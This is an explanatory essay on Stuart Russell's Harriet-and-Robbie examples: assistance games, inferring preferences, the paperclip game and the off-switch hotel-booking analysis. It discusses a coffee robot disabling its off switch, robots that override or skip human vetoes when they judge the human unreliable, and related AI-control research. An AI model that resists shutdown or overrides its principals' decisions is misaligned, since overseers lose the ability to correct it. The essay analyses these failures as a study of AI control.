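# Harriet and Robbie: Stuart Russell's Human-Robot Example for Assistance Games

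## The two characters and the three principles they illustrate

Harriet and Robbie are a human and her robot in *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell's book about keeping control of artificial intelligence. Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the lead author of the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The pair recur in chapters 8 and 9, where Robbie watches Harriet choose a seat on a plane, makes paperclips for her, books her a hotel and takes her orders. Each time, his job is to do what she would want, but he starts without fully knowing what that is. Russell argues that this uncertainty, handled properly, makes Robbie safe.

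The scenes grew out of technical work by Russell and three colleagues. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human, H, and a robot, R. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by the same four researchers, appeared at a conference in 2017. It keeps the letters and notes that H and R could at the extreme represent the human race and all AI systems. Russell likewise writes on page 190 of the book that the reader may take the human for all of humanity and the robot for all machines.

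### The standard model and the coffee argument

Robbie is an alternative to what Russell calls the standard model, in which people build an optimising machine, give it a fixed objective and let it run (page 172). The objective may be a goal to reach, a cost to minimise or a reward to maximise. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell points out that control theory, statistics and economics rest on the same model. The model worked well enough while machines were weak, because people who gave a machine the wrong objective could usually switch it off, correct the mistake and try again.

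Russell argues that nobody can write down completely and correctly what people want. He calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. If an objective leaves something out, an optimiser tends to push that thing to an extreme. For example, on page 140 a passenger tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible, and the car drives at 180 miles per hour.

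In 1951, Alan Turing suggested switching the machine off as a remedy. Russell replies on page 141 that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and that it estimates a 5 per cent chance of someone switching it off on the way. Its expected score (the probability-weighted average over outcomes) is 0.95 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch first. A robot that always chooses the action with the higher expected score will disable the switch, unless doing so carries a penalty of more than 0.05.

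Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, a subgoal that helps with almost any other goal. Russell says this applies equally to a machine whose objective is to cure cancer or calculate the digits of pi. A machine could therefore resist shutdown without any survival instinct, although some people hold that it would do so only if someone had programmed it to value its own existence. The argument requires a machine capable enough to understand its switch and reach it, which no ordinary coffee maker is. It also requires an objective that ignores the wishes of the person at the switch, and Russell sets out to change this second condition. Rewriting the objective so that the machine accepts shutdown is difficult. Soares and colleagues tried it in 2015 and, according to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, could at best make the robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

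### The three principles

Russell's replacement for the fixed objective consists of three principles, which he states on page 173. In paraphrase:

1. The machine has one objective, to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the outset it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell means the three principles as a guide for researchers, not as laws for machines to consult. In a note in the book, he calls the parallel with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics entirely coincidental.

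The first principle leaves Robbie with no stake in his own survival. He may protect himself because Harriet would have to pay for repairs, but never for his own sake. The second gives him a reason to listen. A machine that is sure of its objective learns nothing from people who shout at it to stop, since it already takes its plan to be the best one. A machine that is unsure can treat the shouting as evidence that it has misjudged them. (The hotel booking, in a later section, turns this into a calculation about the off switch.)

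The second principle has little effect without the third. If Robbie could never learn more about Harriet, his uncertainty about what she wants would not change his conduct. He could average over everything she might want and pursue that average as a fixed objective, as in the standard model. Russell explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that this averaging is no longer valid when further evidence about the true objective may arrive. Robbie therefore differs from the coffee robot because he is unsure what Harriet wants and keeps receiving information from her.

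Russell uses "preferences" broadly. He asks the reader to imagine watching two films, each showing a whole future life in enough detail to count as living it, and then saying which is better or that neither is. A person's preferences are the ranking that such comparisons would produce. They cover everything she cares about, however far in the future, including whether she gets help. One of Russell's notes describes someone who likes outcome A better than B but would rather have B than reach A with a machine's help. In that case, the machine should generally not help. Russell avoids the word "values" because it suggests a moral code that somebody has to choose and install.

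Russell admits that this is an idealisation. In a January 2020 profile in Quanta Magazine, he said the two main difficulties are that people act so irrationally that it may be very hard to infer their preferences from their behaviour, and that their preferences change over their lives.

Robbie is meant to serve these preferences without adopting them. Russell writes on page 193 that a robot watching him in the mornings should learn that he sometimes wants coffee, but should not come to want coffee itself. He uses the same distinction to answer the worry that machines will pick up the vices of the people they study. In his example, an official takes bribes because his salary will not pay for his children's education. A machine observing the official would learn how much he wants his children educated and would look for ways to help that harm nobody else. Russell concedes that not every case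 is so easy, and that people who actively want others to suffer may need different treatment.

### The aisle seat

To explain how Robbie could learn Harriet's preferences, Russell starts from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which means inferring what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the programmer supplies a reward and the machine finds behaviour that earns it. In 1997 Russell and two colleagues hoped to train a simulated insect that way, but they got stuck because nobody could say what reward a cockroach was pursuing. On a walk to the supermarket, Russell noticed his own gait changing with the slope and the uneven paving, and saw that they had the problem backwards, because they already had the behaviour and needed to recover the reward from it.

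Robbie and Harriet first appear in this context, on page 192. Robbie wonders how much Harriet prefers aisle seats to window seats. The airline gives her a window seat, and she accepts it without looking at the seat map. She probably noticed it was a window seat and probably was not in a hurry. Robbie reasons that she would have checked the map if she cared much about getting an aisle seat, so it is now considerably more likely that she is roughly indifferent or even likes the window.

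Robbie's reasoning follows Bayes' rule. He starts with a prior, the probabilities he gives to Harriet's possible preferences before he observes her. He multiplies each probability by the chance that she would act as she did if she had that preference, then divides each result by the sum of the results so that they add up to one. Russell gives no figures, so all the numbers below are invented.

| What Harriet may want | Prior | Chance she accepts without checking | Product | Belief afterwards |
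|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefers the aisle | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.074 |
| Roughly indifferent | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.593 |
| Prefers the window | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.333 |

The products add up to 0.54, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Robbie's belief that Harriet strongly wants the aisle has fallen from 40 to about 7 per cent.

The observation changes which seat Robbie books for Harriet's next flight. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by a person's preferences. Suppose an aisle seat has 10 more utility than a window seat if Harriet wants the aisle, 10 less if she wants the window, and the same if she does not mind. Before the observation, the expected advantage of the aisle is 0.40 × 10 − 0.20 × 10 = +2, so Robbie would book the aisle. Afterwards it is about −2.6, so he books the window.

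If Harriet was running for her gate, even someone who strongly prefers the aisle might take whatever the airline offered, say with probability 0.60 instead of 0.10. With the rest of the table unchanged, Robbie's belief that she wants the aisle falls only to 32 per cent, the expected advantage of the aisle stays positive at about 0.8, and he books it. Harriet does the same thing in both cases, so what Robbie learns depends on his assumptions about how her preferences lead to actions. This is why the two "probably"s in Russell's example matter so much.

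### From watching to an assistance game

Russell's colleague Pieter Abbeel used IRL to teach model helicopters aerobatics. They flew better than the human expert because the algorithm recovered the path he was aiming for and left out his small mistakes. But IRL makes two assumptions that don't suit a household robot. One is that the learner will adopt the reward it infers. That works for flying helicopters, but a robot that learns a person likes coffee shouldn't try to drink coffee itself. Russell thinks this is easy to fix by having the robot treat the preferences as the human's rather than its own.

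The other assumption is that the human behaves as if no one were learning from her. Russell's counterexample on page 193 is a robot in medical school that watches a surgeon operate. IRL would treat her movements as the best way to perform the operation. But a surgeon with a student beside her wants the student to learn, so she explains what she is doing, points out cuts that would go too deep and describes what to do if something goes wrong. She would have no reason to do these things if she were alone, so an algorithm that assumes she is alone cannot interpret them.

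An assistance game is a game in which a human, H, and a robot, R, both aim to satisfy the human's preferences, which the robot does not fully know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In their definition, a parameter θ represents the human's preferences. H observes θ and R does not, though both know the prior it comes from. At each step, both see the state of the world *s*, choose actions *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ, and receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ). Each then sees the other's action, the world moves to a new state, and play continues.

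Although the definition doesn't require it, Harriet has reason to teach and Robbie has reason to learn, because they share the payoff and only she knows what it depends on. She may accept a slightly worse result now if her choice shows Robbie how to do much better later. The next section works through an exact case, the paperclip game. Robbie also differs from an employee in economic theory, because he shares Harriet's payoff and has no interests of his own that she must bargain with.

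Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the value of teaching in a simulation. A robot watched a path across a grid, inferred which squares were valuable and then had to act alone. An expert acting only for herself went straight to the better of two good areas and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A teaching path visited both areas. Over 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, robots that had seen teaching paths inferred the preferences more accurately and lost less reward when they acted on their inferences. The "human" was a program that knew how the robot would interpret its moves, so the experiment did not test how well people teach.

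Robbie can also go wrong by assuming that Harriet is teaching him when she isn't. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares two mismatches in games where the human and robot share a payoff. In the first, the human teaches but the robot takes her actions at face value. In the second, the human simply acts but the robot looks for a lesson. The paper proves that the first pair does better in every such game. Robbie would therefore do worse by reading a message into Harriet's unthinking choice of a window seat than by missing a hint she intended.

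### The butler and the superintelligence

Scott Alexander reviewed the book on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in January 2020. He described Robbie as "a sort of Jetsons-esque butler", after the American cartoon about a space-age family with a robot maid, and observed that Harriet's requests were mostly about things like shopping and appointments. He thought that even within this limited framework, Russell reached some of the same extreme questions as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) argued for worrying about far more capable machines.

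The domestic setting makes it clear who knows what. Harriet knows best where she likes to sit, and Robbie's intelligence doesn't change that. Readers can also check Robbie's inference against their own experience of airports, which they could hardly do if he were running a national economy.

Robbie learns less from Harriet's choices once he can do things that she does not understand. She can judge a window seat, but she may not foresee what a new technology will do. Elsewhere in the book (page 138), Russell imagines a machine that cures the acidification of the oceans with a new catalyst, but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere in the process. If Robbie described the catalyst and Harriet approved it, he would learn very little about how she ranks the futures it leads to. Russell acknowledges that assuming a rational human is a simplification. He compares it to an engineer's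 assumption of a perfectly rigid beam, and adds that the human case is probably much worse (page 189). Later work has begun to relax this assumption. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that with a human of limited rationality, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

The seat scene also assumes that Harriet's tastes stay fixed while Robbie studies them. Russell warns on page 139 that if a machine interacts with people for hours a day and controls the information they see, changing what they want may be easier than changing their circumstances. If Robbie had that much influence, he could do well on the first principle by making Harriet easier to please, and he would have partly shaped the behaviour that the third principle treats as evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell lists this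 among the problems his approach still has to solve.

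## How Robbie learns what Harriet wants: the paperclip game and the coffee order

If Harriet knows that Robbie is watching and will act on what he sees, she can also use her choices to tell him something, which she was not trying to do when she accepted a window seat. Chapter 8 of *Human Compatible*, "Provably Beneficial AI," gives a very small example of such communication on pages 194 to 196.

### The paperclip game

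Harriet and Robbie make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth *p* dollars to Harriet and a staple is worth 1 − *p*. Harriet knows *p*, but Robbie at first considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Harriet goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie sees her choice and makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Their shared payoff is the total value of these items to Harriet. The game comes from the 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

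Harriet's best move depends on how Robbie will interpret it, and his interpretation depends on how he thinks she chooses. Game theorists handle this circularity by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a note, Russell finds one by working out each player's best reply to the other in turn until neither strategy changes.

Russell first supposes that Harriet ignores Robbie. She makes two staples if *p* is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each if it is exactly 0.5. If Robbie sees two staples, he infers that *p* is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. He expects 90 staples to be worth 90 × $0.75 = $67.50, compared with $50 for 50 of each, so he makes 90 staples. If he sees one of each, he infers that *p* is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

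Harriet can now improve on her first strategy. If she makes two staples, Robbie makes 90 more, for a total worth $92(1 − *p*). If she makes one of each, he makes 50 of each, for a total worth $51 whatever *p* is. These totals are equal when *p* = 41/92, so she switches from two staples to one of each at about 44.6 cents. By symmetry, she switches to two paperclips at about 55.4 cents. Robbie's best replies to this new strategy are the same as before, so the process stops.

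| Value of a paperclip | Harriet makes | Robbie makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 44.6 cents | 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − *p*) |
| 44.6 to 55.4 cents | 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| Above 55.4 cents | 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92*p* |

Suppose a paperclip is worth 45 cents. On her own, Harriet would make two staples, worth $1.10. In the equilibrium she makes one of each, worth $1.00. She gives up 10 cents to show Robbie that she values the two items about equally, and the pair end up with $51.00 instead of $50.60.

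Nearly all the gain comes from Robbie learning from Harriet's choice, and her teaching adds little. Averaged over all values of *p*, they earn $69.27 in equilibrium. They would average $69.00 if Harriet ignored Robbie but he still learned from her choice, and $51.50 if he ignored her and always made 50 of each.

### Is the solution unique, and is it perfect?

The game has more than one equilibrium, although Russell writes on page 195 that it has only one. Suppose the pair reverse the code, so that two paperclips from Harriet mean "make staples" and two staples mean "make paperclips". If she prefers staples, she makes two paperclips and Robbie makes 90 staples, for a total of 2*p* + 90(1 − *p*), or 90 − 88*p*. She switches to one of each when this total falls to 51, at *p* = 39/88, or about 44.3 cents. Neither player gains by abandoning the reversed code while the other keeps it, so it is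 also an equilibrium. The pair earn about a dollar less on average than with the original code, because Harriet makes the items she values less.

Russell's procedure reaches the natural code because it starts by assuming that Harriet simply makes what she likes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues claim only that their solution is the optimal equilibrium. They also warn that a real machine would face a coordination problem, since nobody can program the human to follow an agreed strategy.

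Harriet and Robbie need a shared convention as well as a shared goal. If Harriet uses the natural code and Robbie the reversed one, they average about $24.80, less than half of what they would earn if he ignored her. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, found the same danger in a different game, where the human is still learning which of several options is best. Strategies that treat the human's actions purely as messages can be optimal in that game, but they can do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes the messages wrongly.

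Russell also says that Robbie acts just as he would if he knew Harriet's preferences exactly, which is true except when *p* is between about 44.44 and 44.57 cents or between about 55.43 and 55.56 cents. In the lower range, Harriet makes two staples, so Robbie makes 90, but a fully informed Robbie would make 50 of each because 90(1 − *p*) is less than 50. At 44.5 cents, Harriet gains 11 cents on her own items by making two staples, while Robbie's 90 staples are worth 5 cents less than 50 of each. Compared with full knowledge, the loss in Robbie's output is never more than 11 cents, so the exceptions barely weaken Russell's point that a rough signal can be enough. It is enough here because Robbie has only three options. If he could make any mixture of the two items, he might need a more precise message.

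### Coffee in the desert

Harriet can also tell Robbie what to do. In the example on pages 203 to 205, she has stopped at a petrol station in the desert and sends him for a cup of coffee, but the station has none. A robot that treats the order as a goal sets off at three miles per hour for the nearest town, 200 miles away, and comes back ten days later with a dried-up cup of coffee. By then the station's owner has given Harriet plenty of iced tea and cola.

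Russell argues that Robbie should treat an order as evidence about what Harriet wants, not as a goal to pursue regardless of the consequences. He first considers a cautious interpretation of the coffee order, that Harriet prefers coffee to no coffee if everything else stays the same. This lets Robbie help even when he knows nothing about her other preferences, but only if fetching the coffee changes nothing else. Coffee usually costs money, and Robbie can't tell from this interpretation how much she would pay.

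Robbie learns more from the fact that Harriet asked. Russell draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who studied how people convey more than their words literally mean. Harriet probably would not have asked for coffee if she had thought the nearest cup was 200 miles away. Robbie can infer that she wants coffee and believes it is available nearby at a reasonable price. If she is right, he buys it, but if it turns out to cost $22, he should probably go back and tell her. She may only have wanted something to wake her up, in which case tea would do.

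As with the paperclips, Robbie asks what would have to be true of Harriet for her to act this way. But he now has to infer her beliefs as well as her preferences, and the same order fits many combinations of the two. She may be desperate for coffee and know that it is far away, or she may want it only a little and be mistaken about the station. In the first case, a long trip might be right. Russell solves the paperclip game mathematically, but he only describes the reasoning about the coffee order.

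A robot that interprets orders will sometimes disobey them. Hadfield-Menell shows that in an order-following game, a robot can do better than the human would alone only if it sometimes departs from her orders. Departing from them is useful if the robot has a good model of her preferences, but if the model leaves out something she cares about, the robot can keep making bad choices indefinitely.

### When the truth is missing from the prior

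A prior is misspecified if it gives zero probability to the preferences Harriet actually has, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. On page 201, Robbie is certain that Harriet values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents, but its true value to her is 12 cents. Russell says Robbie will eventually become certain that the value is 25 cents.

A note explains how more data can make Robbie more confident of a wrong answer. Robbie offers Harriet four paperclips for one staple, and she refuses. She is right to, because she values a paperclip at 12 cents and a staple at 88, so she would be giving up 88 cents for 48. But every value Robbie considers possible makes her refusal a mistake. If paperclips were worth 25 cents and staples 75, refusing would cost her 25 cents. If they were worth 30 and 70, it would cost her 50. Robbie assumes that people make expensive mistakes less often than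 cheap ones, so he takes the refusal as evidence for 25 cents over 30. To use an invented figure, suppose each extra 25 cents of cost halves the chance of a mistake. After ten refusals, the evidence would favour 25 cents over 30 by a factor of 1,024, although the true value is 12.

Russell's remedy is for Robbie to give some probability to every logically possible preference of Harriet's. This is easy if a single number describes her preference. A bell curve that covers negative values even allows for the possibility that she would pay to be rid of staples. But a single number isn't enough if, for example, she values paperclips at 12 cents on weekdays and 80 cents at weekends.

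Harriet may also care about things that Robbie has not thought of. On page 202, she is concerned about the climate, and Robbie's list of possible concerns includes sea level, temperature, rainfall and several others, but not the colour of the sky. Robbie will turn the sky orange if doing so would slightly improve the things on the list.

Russell suggests that Robbie should allow for an unlimited number of unknown concerns and look for another when Harriet does something that the known ones can't explain. Russell knew of no working system of this kind when he wrote the book. The approach also depends on Harriet doing something that reveals the missing concern. Nobody has ever offered her a choice of sky colours, so her past behaviour may contain no clue. Robbie would have to describe the orange sky to her before acting, which he would do only if he suspected that it mattered.

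### The slap

Even with a prior that covers everything, Robbie can infer the wrong preferences if he misunderstands how Harriet's preferences lead to her actions. On page 234, she loses her temper and slaps ten-year-old Alice, and may regret it immediately. Robbie should usually conclude that she was angry and lost control, not that she enjoys hurting children. The Go champion Lee Sedol played at least one move against AlphaGo that guaranteed his defeat. Russell says a sensible observer would infer that he wanted to win but couldn't work out the right move.

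Behaviour alone does not establish these conclusions, even though they seem obvious to people, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and contains all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions. Harriet may love Alice and have a bad temper. She may be perfectly rational and want to do everything she does, including the slap. Or she may want the opposite of everything she does and always choose the actions that serve her wants worst. All three accounts predict the same behaviour, so Robbie could not tell them apart even by watching her forever.

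When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help. They measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. "She wants whatever she does" needs little more than a description of Harriet's behaviour, while the sensible account must also specify which of her actions are mistakes. Reversing both the wants and the planner in the sensible account also gives a theory of about the same length that fits her behaviour equally well. The argument is not fully formal, because program length depends on the programming language and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable. But anyone who hopes that more data and a preference for simplicity will be enough now has to show why. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that Robbie needs "normative assumptions" about people's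 wants or rationality, which observation alone cannot supply.

Russell looks to cognitive science for help, writing on page 233 that researchers need to understand human thinking well enough for machines to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. People can already do some of this by using their own minds to simulate other people's. Machines lack this advantage, so he proposes starting with the main ways people depart from rationality. One is that they pursue whatever task they are in the middle of without considering every alternative. Another is emotion, which can also be informative. If Harriet is angry because Alice won't do her homework, Robbie can learn how much Harriet wants Alice to do well at school.

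This is a reasonable research programme, but it does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann. A psychologist who classes the slap as a loss of control has already assumed something about what Harriet really wants. Most people would share that assumption, and Robbie's designers could give it to him too. Russell's third principle, about learning from behaviour, therefore needs a qualification, because Robbie needs some assumptions before he can learn from behaviour.

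### Can anyone build Robbie?

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a much larger one, based on the building game Minecraft. A human wants to build a particular house, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding air or one of nine kinds of block. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. The pair gains a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and loses a point for each incorrect one.

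A standard reinforcement learning method failed because most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network estimates which block belongs at each location and what the human will do next, and the assistant uses these estimates to simulate possible moves before choosing one. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plans similarly in chess and Go but is given the rules and the goal.

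The assistant also needed a model of the human to train with. Simulated humans trained only to score well were poor substitutes for people because they finished about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 per cent. Laidlaw and colleagues got the best results from a simulated human that combined planning with imitation of real players, using recordings of only five people. With this simulated human, the assistant built 26 per cent of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built about 3 per cent.

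Real people then built the same house alone and with different assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. With AssistanceZero, they also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. Participants were impressed that when they removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant would remove similar ones.

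This is good evidence that a machine can act usefully while unsure of a complicated goal, but weaker evidence about the failures described above. The researchers trained the assistant on a collection of houses, and any house a person could want was some arrangement of the same ten options, so nothing corresponded to the missing sky colour. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a version for language models that replaces the houses with written descriptions of tasks, with one model playing the human and another judging the result. Those descriptions would still cover tasks, which are much narrower than preferences over whole future lives.

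*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) studies a human and an assistant who play repeatedly and have to learn a common code as they go. Even the paperclip game, with *p* rounded to whole cents, has more than 10⁴⁹ possible pairs of strategies. The paper gives efficient algorithms whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair would have earned. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction in general, unless a widely held belief about the limits of computation is false. The two players learn faster if they start with a shared way of translating human actions into assistant strategies.

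These guarantees require the human to follow an algorithm too, which Harriet would not do. The assistant also sees the reward after every round, whereas Robbie has to judge how well he has done from Harriet's behaviour.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies games in which the robot can learn the goal from a single action. In its example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The human wants either shape A, which needs both new blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot initially gives A a probability of 20 per cent, and the human puts her block at the side. A robot using ordinary IRL reasons that someone who wanted A would certainly do this, while someone who wanted B would do it half the time. The probability it gives A rises only to 33 per cent, so it puts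 its own block on top and completes B. It would also have completed B if she had put her block on top, so she has no way to get A.

A robot that expects her to be teaching instead infers from a block at the side that she wants A, because she could have put the block on top just as easily if she wanted B. With this code, the human always gets the shape she wants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that such a code is optimal whenever every goal has its own signal and sending a signal never lowers the reward. The paperclip game doesn't meet these conditions, since Harriet has only three signals for a whole range of values and sometimes has to give up some reward to send one.

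The code also depends on the human using it. With the same 20 per cent prior, a human who wants B and places her block without thinking will put it at the side half the time, and the robot will then build A. Overall, the pair get the right shape 60 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent with the ordinary robot. This agrees with the earlier finding that it is safer for a robot to overlook teaching than to assume it wrongly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot responds more to what people do and so gives them more control. This control is an advantage for people who know the code.

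A broader objection is that an assistance game describes how a good assistant would behave but not how to build one. Developers of modern AI systems train a network until it performs well on examples, rather than writing its reasoning by hand, and many different internal procedures could produce the same performance. Only some of those procedures would keep track of what people might want. AssistanceZero partly avoids this problem because its designers built in a component that predicts the goal. They could do so because they could list the possible blocks at each location, but nobody has a comparable list for everything Harriet cares about.

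On pages 209 and 210, Russell imagines Robbie Mark I building a more intelligent successor, Robbie Mark II. Mark I wants Harriet's preferences satisfied, so he has reason to pass on everything he knows about them, along with any uncertainty. But Russell concedes that Mark I can't easily predict what a more advanced machine will do. Russell thinks a more serious problem is that there is no clear mathematical definition of what it means for a real machine to have a purpose.

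Russell's example is AlphaGo, which seems to have the purpose of winning but sometimes makes losing mistakes, and plays more or less at random once it calculates that it cannot win. In some games it might behave exactly like a machine designed to give its opponent an exciting match. Russell says that talking about a robot with a given purpose is fine for building intuition but cannot lead to theorems about real machines. An engineer who watches Robbie being helpful cannot tell from his behaviour alone that helping Harriet is his purpose, a difficulty similar to the one Robbie has with Harriet's slap.

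## Why Robbie lets Harriet switch him off: the hotel booking

If engineers cannot tell from Robbie's behaviour whether he is trying to help Harriet, they need to be able to stop him. Russell calls the off switch the core of the control problem. A machine with a fixed objective, like the coffee robot, has a reason to disable its switch. In *Provably Beneficial AI* (pages 196 to 200), Russell uses a hotel booking to show how uncertainty gives Robbie a reason to leave the switch alone.

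### The booking

Robbie, now Harriet's personal assistant, is thinking of booking her an expensive hotel. He doesn't know whether she would find it worth the price. He thinks the booking's net value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60, with an average of +10. He has three choices.

| Robbie's choice | What happens | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Book at once | Harriet gets the hotel, whatever it is worth to her | 10 |
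| Switch himself off | No booking | 0 |
| Explain the plan and wait | 40% chance she switches him off (0), 60% chance she lets him book (30 on average) | 18 |

Harriet knows what the hotel is worth to her, so she stops Robbie if the value is negative and lets him go ahead if it is positive. The value has a 0.6 probability of being positive, in which case it lies between 0 and 60 and averages 30, so the expected value of letting Harriet decide is 0.6 × 30 = 18.

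Robbie gains by letting Harriet choose between two things he could have done himself, because she knows whether she would like the hotel and he does not. If he books at once, there is a 40 per cent chance that she dislikes it, with an average loss of 20. Her veto removes this expected loss of 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with a lightning strike, which does not depend on what Harriet wants. If lightning stopped Robbie 40 per cent of the time, it would stop good bookings as often as bad ones, and waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6.

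Russell proves the general result in a note. Let *u* be the hotel's value to Harriet and *P*(*u*) Robbie's probability density for it. Let *G* be the integral of *u* × *P*(*u*) over all positive values of *u*, and let −*L* be the same integral over all negative values. Booking at once is worth *G* − *L*. Waiting is worth *G*, because Harriet switches Robbie off when *u* is negative, making the outcome worth zero. Waiting therefore beats booking by *L* and beats switching off by *G*, and neither is negative. In the hotel case, *G* is 18 and *L* is 8. Waiting is strictly the best choice unless Robbie is certain whether Harriet would approve.

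### What the result depends on

The proof shows that Robbie has some incentive to wait, but the incentive may be tiny. If asking takes up Harriet's time, he should ask about the hotel only if the interruption lowers her payoff by less than 8. Russell accepts this and remarks that if Harriet gets grumpy about interruptions, she shouldn't be surprised when Robbie sometimes does things she doesn't like.

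Suppose Harriet makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the hotel is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 18(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 18 − 26*e*. Once *e* exceeds about 0.31, this falls below 10, the value of booking immediately, so Robbie books without asking. How much error he will tolerate depends heavily on his prior.

| Robbie's prior | Best he can do alone | Waiting, if Harriet never errs | Gain | Error rate at which he stops waiting |
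|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10, by booking | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| −60 to 40 | 0, by switching himself off | 8 | 8 | 31% |
| −5 to 55 | 25, by booking | 25.2 | 0.2 | 0.8% |

With the last prior, Robbie is 92 per cent sure that Harriet will like the hotel, and the worst case is mild. If Harriet makes the wrong decision even one time in a hundred, that is enough to make him go ahead without asking her.

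Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Harriet errs mostly when little is at stake. She lets Robbie book a hotel worth *u* to her with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*u*/β)), where a larger β means more errors. With an invented β of 10, she wrongly approves a hotel worth −10 about 27 per cent of the time, but one worth −40 only 2 per cent of the time. Under the original prior, she is wrong in about 14 per cent of cases overall, and waiting is worth about 16.5. It would be worth 14.4 if the same number of errors were spread evenly across all hotels.

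Designers can't solve the problem by making Robbie more doubtful than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the extra doubt strengthens his incentive to wait but makes him less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions he can choose from.

Russell thinks Robbie should sometimes refuse to defer. If Robbie is a self-driving car and Harriet is his naughty two-year-old passenger, he should not let her switch him off on a motorway. He knows fairly well that she needs to arrive safely, and he can learn almost nothing from her decisions about whether he is driving badly.

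Adults make mistakes too. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order from a human at every step and decides whether to follow it. If the robot has a correct model of the human, acting on everything it has learned from her orders works at least as well on average as following each one. The two policies are the same only if she never makes a mistake. Otherwise, the robot can use her past orders to recognize that the latest one is a mistake.

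As in Hadfield-Menell's order-following game, the advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. In simulations, a robot with such a model disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. It mistook orders that served the missing concern for errors. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant concerns was more obedient and still did better than a purely obedient one. Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey the first ten orders while checking whether its model can explain them, and keep obeying if it can't. They conclude that designers should for now err on the side of obedience, which is good advice if nobody can list everything Harriet cares about.

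### Hearing Harriet and heeding her

Robbie may also misunderstand a decision that Harriet makes correctly. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives Robbie a prior from −10 to 90, so that booking at once is worth 40 and waiting is worth 40.5. Harriet's answer might not reflect what she wants, because the line is noisy or because she is lying or deceiving herself. If the chance of this exceeds about 1.2 per cent, Robbie expects to do better by booking without asking.

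Even then, Robbie loses nothing by hearing her answer, provided he can ignore it. Suppose 2 per cent of answers are misleading and Harriet says no. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she would like the hotel falls from 90 to about 16 per cent. But she would gain 45 on average if she likes it and lose only 5 if she doesn't, so booking still has an expected value of about +2.8, and Robbie would book anyway. Deferring to Harriet differs from learning from her answer because it commits him to doing what she decides.

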